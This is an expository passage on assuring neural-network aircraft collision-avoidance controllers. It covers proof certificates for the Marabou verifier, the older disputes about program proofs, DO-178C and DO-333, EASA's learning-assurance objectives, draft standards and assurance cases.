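A verifier can make its proofs easier to check by producing a certificate with each one, a record of the reasoning that a second program can follow. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to the verifier Marabou. The certificate is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. Each branch ends with a short list of multipliers showing that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

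The two-neuron network from earlier, $f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x - 0.5)$, shows how this works. To prove that the output never reaches 0.6, the verifier assumes that $y \ge 0.6$ and looks for a contradiction. With $b$ and $c$ as the second neuron's input and output, the equations are

$$x - c - y = 0 \quad (1), \qquad x - b - 0.5 = 0 \quad (2)$$

If the neuron is inactive, then $b \le 0$ and $c = 0$. The certificate for this branch is the pair of multipliers $(1, -1)$, which tells the checker to subtract equation (2) from equation (1):

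$$b - c - y + 0.5 = 0$$

The left side can be at most $0 - 0 - 0.6 + 0.5 = -0.1$, so it cannot equal zero. If the neuron is active, there is a third equation, $c - b = 0$, and the multipliers are $(1, -1, 1)$. The combination is $0.5 - y = 0$, and the left side is again at most $-0.1$. Both branches end in a contradiction, which proves the property. The checker only had to multiply, add and compare, and its result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

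Isac and colleagues tried this on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported a proof for 113 of the 180 combinations, and recording the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average. Of the more than 1.46 million branch endings in the certificates, 77 failed the check. In 97 of the 113 proofs, every branch passed. The team sent the 77 failures to cvc5, a slower and more precise solver, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that the branches did end in a contradiction, so Marabou's conclusions were correct even though its recorded reasons for those branches were wrong.

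These certificates do not cover Marabou's first stage, which simplifies each problem before recording starts, so the checker cannot detect an error there. The team also had to switch off some of Marabou's faster methods because those methods could not yet produce certificates.

The checker is also a program, and the first version was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the reliability of the result then depends on the checker. A checker is much simpler than a verifier, though, so proving the checker correct is more realistic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the C++ checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker calculates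 with exact numbers, and they proved that it uses Farkas' lemma correctly.

On 90 problems about a small robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ version, which took about 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues expect better data structures to reduce the gap. They also proved that each split covers all the cases and that each rule for tightening limits is valid, but they leave a proof of the complete checker for future work.

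Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation certificates require or make them more general. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that proves the property for a simplified network, then adds a second proof that the simplification is valid for the original. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions that would work with any solver.

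A certificate guards against errors in the verifier's reasoning, but it doesn't account for differences between the network computed in exact arithmetic and the installed one. Desmartin and colleagues' checker uses exact arithmetic, so it confirms a result about the exact network. Engineers would still need a margin, a fixed order of operations or a run on the flight computer to extend that result to the aircraft.

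### When the input is an image

Properties are much harder to write for a camera image than for the seven numbers that describe an ACAS Xu encounter. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues, studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a picture of the runway. The picture has only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey per pixel there are about $10^{308}$ possible pictures, and almost all of them look like random noise. A property that had to hold for every picture would be useless, and no one has a formula for identifying the pictures that show a runway.

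Researchers often verify local robustness instead. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues did this for an image classifier under development at Airbus. They varied the noise, brightness and contrast of the images and found that the classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to the other two. That is useful to its designers, but local robustness concerns only small changes to images they already have, so it does not cover a snowy runway unless those images include one.

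In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang use traffic signs to show how hard it is to specify the full task. In one published example, changing a single pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green. Robustness rules out that kind of error for images close to a given picture, but it doesn't define what a traffic sign looks like. They include a photograph of a real sign in Alaska to show how far signs can depart from the expected pattern.

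Closed-loop properties avoid part of this problem because they usually concern the state of the physical system, as Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. For example, "the aircraft stays on the runway" does not mention pixels. Sydney Katz and colleagues proved this property for the taxiing controller by joining it to an image-generating network, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark.

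The team judged the generated images by measuring how well the generator reproduced a set of simulator images, which is a test on a finite sample. If the generator never produces a certain shadow, the proof does not cover that shadow. A proof about a vision-based controller therefore depends on testing and can't replace it. ACAS Xu avoids this dependence only because other equipment has already turned the sensor signals into seven numbers.

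### The older dispute about program proofs

Computer scientists argued about many of these issues long before neural controllers existed. In a 1979 article, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis claimed that mathematicians trust a theorem because of a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They argued that proofs of program correctness get no such attention because they are long and boring. They imagined a programmer who feeds a program into a verifier and comes back hours later to find thousands of lines of proof and the word "verified". They saw little reason for that programmer to feel confident.

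They were right that nobody will read such proofs. No reviewer will study 1.46 million branch endings for ACAS Xu. But people can read the checker, which is short, and mathematicians have studied Farkas' lemma for more than a century. Desmartin and colleagues list earlier computer-checked proofs of it in three systems. People can apply the social process to the lemma and the checker, and a machine can apply both to each branch. The 1979 objection still largely applies to proofs without a certificate, which include most of the results about these controllers.

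De Millo and his co-authors also complained that formal specifications of real programs are as long and error-prone as the programs themselves. This is more of a problem for closed-loop proofs, whose specifications include equations of motion, pilot responses and sensor errors, than for the ten ACAS Xu properties, each of which describes the behaviour of a network with 13,000 trained parameters in a few lines. Their further objection, that programs change too often for proofs to keep up, is somewhat weaker now because current tools can recheck the ten properties within hours after retraining.

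The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but people can know the effects of running a program on a physical machine only through observation. Any proof about the machine is conditional on assumptions about how the machine behaves. Several verification researchers protested that they had never claimed otherwise. Fetzer did not consider the social process the main issue, because a proof's validity does not depend on how many people accept it.

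Fetzer's point applies in full to neural controllers, even those with a certificate. For example, Szász and colleagues built networks for which the exact function has the proved property but the running program does not. Radiation can also change a number in a computer's memory during flight, leaving the aircraft with a network that no one has verified. Engineers guard against this with error-correcting memory, and they know from testing how well it works.

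But a simulation depends on the physical machine in the same way, unless the testers run it on the flight computer, and even then the aircraft and sensors are simulated. Fetzer's argument is therefore no reason to prefer simulation to proof. It does show that, before a proof about the network can support a conclusion about an aircraft, engineers have to establish by observation how the flight computer does arithmetic, how the aircraft responds to an advisory, and how accurate the sensors are.

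## What counts as adequate assurance

An operator cannot fit a collision avoidance system until a regulator has approved it, so somebody has to decide how much evidence of each kind is enough. Regulators and industry have agreed on this for conventional avionics software but not for neural networks, and their drafts for neural networks so far leave out the most critical functions.

### What conventional software has to show

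The agreed standard for adequate assurance of airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE issued in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers assess the worst effect a software error could have. This sets the design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
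|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition within every decision |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no set amount |
| E | none | 0 | no set amount |

Developers write requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to code from, and record which code serves which requirement. With this record, known as traceability, a reviewer can spot a requirement that nobody implemented or code that serves no requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

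At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change a decision by itself. For the rule "alert if the intruder is near and getting nearer", this takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

None of this produces a failure probability. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. DO-178C requires software developers to follow a process strict enough to leave few errors, rather than to demonstrate the rate. Inferring the rate from that process is a matter of engineering judgement.

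### Credit for proof under DO-333

DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers meet many of the objectives with formal methods instead of reviews and tests. Airbus, for example, has used proof in place of unit tests on some of its flight software.

Developers receive the credit only if the method is sound, they justify every assumption, and the mathematical model faithfully represents the software. When a proof replaces tests, there may be no test runs for measuring structural coverage. The developers must then show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about code cannot show that the hardware executes it correctly.

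DO-178C requires developers to qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking, which means providing evidence that the tool works. A neural network verifier would normally fall under this rule. If a separate program checks every proof, developers could argue for qualifying only the checker, which is much smaller than the verifier.

### Why a trained network fits poorly

SAE International, the American engineering standards body, worked with EUROCAE to identify gaps in the existing standards. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why developers cannot reliably use those standards for AI. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives three aerospace companies' view of the main difficulties, which are that a network's behaviour comes from its training data rather than written requirements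 and that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

Structural coverage also stops being informative. The program that runs a ReLU network repeats the same few steps of multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. Almost any input makes some neurons active and others inactive, so a single test can exercise all the code. Random weights would give the same coverage as trained ones.

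Small networks can still pass the conventional process when the stakes are lower. Christensen and colleagues cite work that demonstrated this up to level C, including a classifier for runway signs. They also cite a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

The ACAS Xu networks would fit DO-333 better than most, because the lookup table specifies the right advisory for every state on its grid. The ten properties from 2017 would not be enough by themselves, because a device that ignores its inputs can satisfy the first five. The condition that requirements be complete is meant to rule out such gaps.

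### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a non-binding 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act by themselves under human oversight. A controller that only advises a pilot would be at Level 1. The paper lists objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them, which EASA calls anticipated means of compliance.

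Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

1. The developers write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect data that represent this domain and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the network, adjusting it until it performs well enough on the validation set.
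4. They verify the trained network on the test set.
5. They convert the network into the version that will run on the aircraft.
6. They check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour, then install it and verify the complete system.

If poor test results lead developers to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent.

Objective LM-04 asks for a quantified limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in operation. EASA gives a standard limit from statistical learning theory as an example. With $N$ training examples, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

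$$|E_{\text{operation}} - E_{\text{training}}| < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. For one ACAS Xu network, $N$ is about 2.7 million, its share of the 120 million states in the table. If $d$ is about 13,000, the number of trained weights, and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. ($d$ is probably higher for a deep network, which would raise the limit.) A limit that large is useless for a network that disagrees with its table in a few per cent of states. Reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 230 billion examples.

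EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it accepts limits calculated from a large separate test set, which makes LM-04 a statistical testing requirement in practice.

Under Objective LM-10 of EASA's concept paper, developers verify the trained network against its requirements. EASA recommends testing for this, with an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. Christensen and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet its objectives, even though it recommends tests for LM-10.

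### Where EASA mentions formal methods

| Objective | What the developer has to do | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | verify behaviour against the requirements | EASA recommends tests instead |
| LM-12 | verify stability throughout the operational design domain | EASA suggests a set of verification cases |
| LM-13 | verify robustness in adverse conditions | "promising", but limited to local evaluations so far |
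| IMP-06 | show that conversion for the aircraft has preserved the network's properties | EASA expects specific methods "to be necessary", with formal methods as its example |

None of these objectives requires a proof that the trained network behaves safely. IMP-06 comes closest to requiring formal methods, but it concerns whether the installed network matches the trained one. Under LM-13, EASA suggests using formal methods to search for inputs that make the network fail. Developers can then add those inputs to the training data.

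EASA's remark about local evaluations is fair for networks that process images but too pessimistic for small collision avoidance networks. Verifiers have determined whether a property holds over the entire operating range of one such network and have proved, under simplified assumptions, that aircraft stay separated in closed loop.

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* is more favourable, finding that formal methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several key objectives of Issue 02. Its industrial example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. It recommends no particular method or tool. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete means of compliance, and has published the final report. According to Issue 02, the guidance for LM-04, LM-13 and LM-14 should benefit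 from MLEAP.

### Rules still in draft

EASA has started to turn the concept paper into regulation. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, where proof is optional for most purposes. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications are generic and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation.

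On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Christensen and colleagues report that LM-10 carries over almost word for word. LM-04 becomes two objectives, one for a limit predicted in advance and one for checking generalisation afterwards.

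SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published their joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The page for the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

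The first issue will cover only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA will also initially refuse machine learning in items at level A or B. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong ACAS X advisory could be catastrophic. If regulators agree and assign the controller to level A or B, the first issue will not cover it and EASA will not initially accept it, however good its proofs are.

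Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA allows no reduction in assurance just because the network is one part of a larger system, so adding a safety net to reduce the network's responsibility would not by itself lower the assurance required.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. An applicant describes a proposed system, then the FAA and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will show compliance. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap calls for starting with low-risk functions, and the agency's first approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

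Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins. A compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed too much computation, much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table. Collins chose a level D function, for which the pilot makes every decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper, but did not treat the network being only one component of the software as a reason to relax its requirements.

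The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about certain characteristics of a trained network, including its precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Most of these call for measurement on data, although a robustness proof would directly put a bound on the sensitivity.

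The FAA objects that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a network rather than on the network they deploy. Verification fits the FAA's preference well, because a verifier analyses the finished network regardless of how it was trained. EASA mainly worries about whether the standard will be ready in time for EASA's own rules. The standard's drafters lean towards measured performance, and in their presentation they call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

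### An assurance case for a neural controller

When no standard fits exactly, developers can present an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides one claim about the system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such arguments, uses boxes for claims and evidence and arrows to show what supports what.

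The designers of the hybrid ACAS Xu controller, which combines neural networks with a safety net, published their certification argument in this notation. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the argument treats the lookup table as the formal specification. If the hybrid controller always gives the table's advisory, the developers have exhaustively verified it against its requirements.

A short assurance case along these lines could begin with the claim that the controller is safe enough for a specific type of unmanned aircraft in a specific airspace. Everything in the table below would have to hold.

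| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup table is safe enough for this use | simulated encounters, flight tests of the table version | local traffic differs from the encounter model |
| The controller gives the table's advisory for every input it can receive | a proof, or a run of every input | a verifier error, or unchecked scores when there are several intruders |
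| Rounding the inputs does not make the advice unsafe | simulation or closed-loop proof of the rounded system | coarse grid steps near the intruder |
| The flight computer reproduces the verified outputs | tests on that computer, DO-178C evidence for the surrounding code | a memory fault or a later software change |
| Sensors and pilots perform as the other claims assume | flight tests and trials in service | a slow crew or an unusual sensor error |
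| The system detects when it leaves its permitted conditions and hands over safely | tests of the monitor and the fallback | detection with too little time left |

Proof gives the strongest support for the second claim, because testing a sample of inputs would leave the rest uncertain. Proof cannot support the fifth claim, because only observation can show how sensors and pilots perform. Simulation provides most of the support for the first claim, because the table's quality depends on the mix of encounters in which it will be used.

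The third claim has a gap if the original system interpolates between grid points, because its simulations and flight tests then do not fully apply to a hybrid controller that rounds. If the original system already rounds, as Boniol and colleagues report for ACAS Xu, those results include the effects of rounding, provided both systems use the same grid.

A controller that was not trained to approximate a lookup table would need a different assurance case. The developers would claim that no near mid-air collision can occur under stated conditions, that real encounters meet those conditions most of the time, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A closed-loop proof would support the first claim, traffic data the second, and simulation the third.

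### The safety net designers' claim of compliance

Christensen and colleagues map their safety nets to the objectives of Issue 02. The mapping is their own assessment, not EASA's. They argue that the generalisation gap is exactly zero, which would satisfy LM-04, because they ran the networks on every grid point and stored every error. They count the same run as complete requirements-based verification under LM-10 and under IMP-11, its counterpart for the installed network. They also describe meeting LM-12, LM-13 and several other objectives as a by-product of the run.

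The argument is strong for LM-04 and LM-10, as long as the table is the accepted specification and the aircraft rounds every input to the grid. If the developers have checked every input the network can receive, they do not need a test set separate from the training data. For IMP-11, the developers would also have to repeat the run with the final software on the flight computer, because the published timings come from a workstation.

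The argument is weaker for LM-12, which concerns disturbances such as sensor noise. A system can match the table and still be unstable. Because the grid is coarse, a small measurement error can shift the rounded state to another grid point and change the advisory, even though both advisories match the table. For LM-13, EASA suggests tests with inputs from outside the operational design domain, and a run over the grid includes no such inputs.

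Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their worst network is certifiable, because the stored exceptions correct all its errors. That follows if certification requires only agreement with the table. A regulator would still have to accept the table, the rounding and the use of machine learning at the required assurance level.

### Whether proof can replace tests

Christensen and colleagues say their design meets LM-10 and IMP-11 without a separate verification campaign after training. DO-333 partly supports this position, since it allows proofs to replace some tests but still requires others on the target computer. Irfan and colleagues say testing increases confidence and present verification as an addition to it, while EASA's recommendations put testing first.

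A closed-loop proof could reduce the number of simulated encounters considerably. Suppose it rules out NMACs in 98% of encounters, counted by how often they occur in traffic. Only the other 2% can then go wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 in a million, testers need $n$ clean encounters from that 2%, where

$$0.02 \times \frac{3}{n} = 2 \times 10^{-6}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 30{,}000$$

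Without the proof, they would need 1.5 million clean encounters from all traffic.

The saving depends on two facts that the proof cannot establish. Engineers need traffic data to know that the share is 98%, and the proof's assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders have to hold within that share. Tests in the proved region are one way to discover that these assumptions fail in real encounters, so developers who skip those tests save the most effort but lose that check. It would be more prudent to move most simulations to the unproved encounters and keep some realistic tests everywhere.

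### Whether proof and test can give one number

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to combine all the evidence into a single probability that can be compared with regulators' numerical targets, but the result can depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. A proof could justify a higher starting probability that the controller never fails. If it persuades assessors to start at 99%, their confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion is still almost exactly 99% after 1.5 million encounters without a failure. Assessors cannot calculate that starting figure from a formula. They have to judge whether the property was the right one, the aircraft model was accurate and the verifier had no relevant bugs.

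Proof and testing combine more usefully when each covers a separate safeguard. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems in which either of two channels can prevent a failure. They showed that the chance of both failing together is at most $p_A \times p_B$, where $p_A$ is the probability that the first channel fails when needed and $p_B$ is the probability that the second has any fault. This holds even if the channels do not fail independently. If testing supported a $p_A$ of 1 in 10,000 for a complex controller and a proof supported a $p_B$ of 1 in 20 for a simple backup, the chance of both failing would be at most 5 in a million.

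The assessors' doubts about the two numbers may still have a common cause, such as a sensor error that neither team considered. In collision avoidance, there is also rarely a second channel that is both simple enough to prove correct and able to take over with seconds left.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that confidence in an assurance case should not be reduced to a single measure. They first ask whether the argument is logically sound and whether the evidence for each basic claim is strong enough. Reviewers should then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record how the developers resolved each one. Any remaining doubts should be visible, so that somebody consciously accepts the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mostly to weigh individual pieces of evidence.

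The case for a single number is that it forces assessors to be explicit and makes systems comparable. But the largest doubts about the neural controllers concern whether the models of pilots, sensors and traffic are right. An assessor who puts a 5% probability on an unexamined assumption obscures those doubts. From a list of defeaters, meaning specific reasons the safety argument might fail, the next engineer would at least know what to investigate.

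### Which standard of safety to apply

Developers also disagree about what the evidence should show. Whether the neural ACAS Xu prototype and similar networks count as adequately assured depends on the standard.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| The aircraft never collide | fails, because Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight |
| The network always gives the table's advisory | fails, unless a safety net corrects it |
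| The risk is no higher than with the table | roughly met in simulation, with 1.451 NMACs per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.472 |
| The risk is lower than with the present system | undecided, because unmanned aircraft have no agreed system to compare with |

The natural goal of a closed-loop proof is to show that the system never collides, but this can be proved only under assumptions that exclude some encounters. Someone has to decide whether those encounters are rare enough to accept.

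It is easy to check whether a network agrees with the table, and reviewers do not have to judge the table again if a regulator has already accepted it. But requiring agreement penalises harmless differences and preserves the table's faults. Comparing the network's risk with the table's allows harmless differences. However, the small advantage of 1.451 over 1.472 is weak evidence of an improvement, and an average can hide collisions that the network causes and the table would have avoided.

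The comparison with the present system matters most to passengers. ACAS Xa had lower NMAC rates than TCAS on all three official encounter sets that Lee and colleagues reproduced, so refusing it for lack of a complete proof would have kept a worse system in use. The same argument could justify a neural controller that is better than its predecessor on average but occasionally steers an aircraft into a collision the old system would have avoided. The people in that aircraft would still have a valid complaint, despite the better average.

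EASA holds that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which is compatible with either of the last two standards. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit". The required assurance level could drop by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. If the summary is accurate, a collision avoidance controller with catastrophic failure modes could not receive this credit.

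A reasonable standard would limit the overall risk and set a much stricter limit on collisions that the controller itself causes. Simulation can estimate the overall risk. For collisions the controller causes, a proof or a backward search can find rare failures that random encounters would miss.

### Who has to be persuaded

Regulators make the formal decision, and their staff may not have the expertise to judge a neural network proof. EASA advises other authorities to ask what documents, test evidence and access they need, and what to send for independent assessment. Because aircraft cross borders, one regulator's approval is often not enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that unless the FAA and EASA agree on a common process, manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice, and the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

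Pilots are a different audience because they see the advisory but not the evidence behind it. EASA's concept paper sets separate objectives for what a system should explain to its users. Too much explanation would be a problem in collision avoidance, where a crew may have only seconds to begin a turn.

Most of the closed-loop proofs assume that the pilot follows every advisory immediately, so whether they apply also depends on pilots' confidence in the system. If the extra alerts from the retrained HorizontalCAS networks lead pilots to hesitate or ignore the system, those proofs no longer apply.
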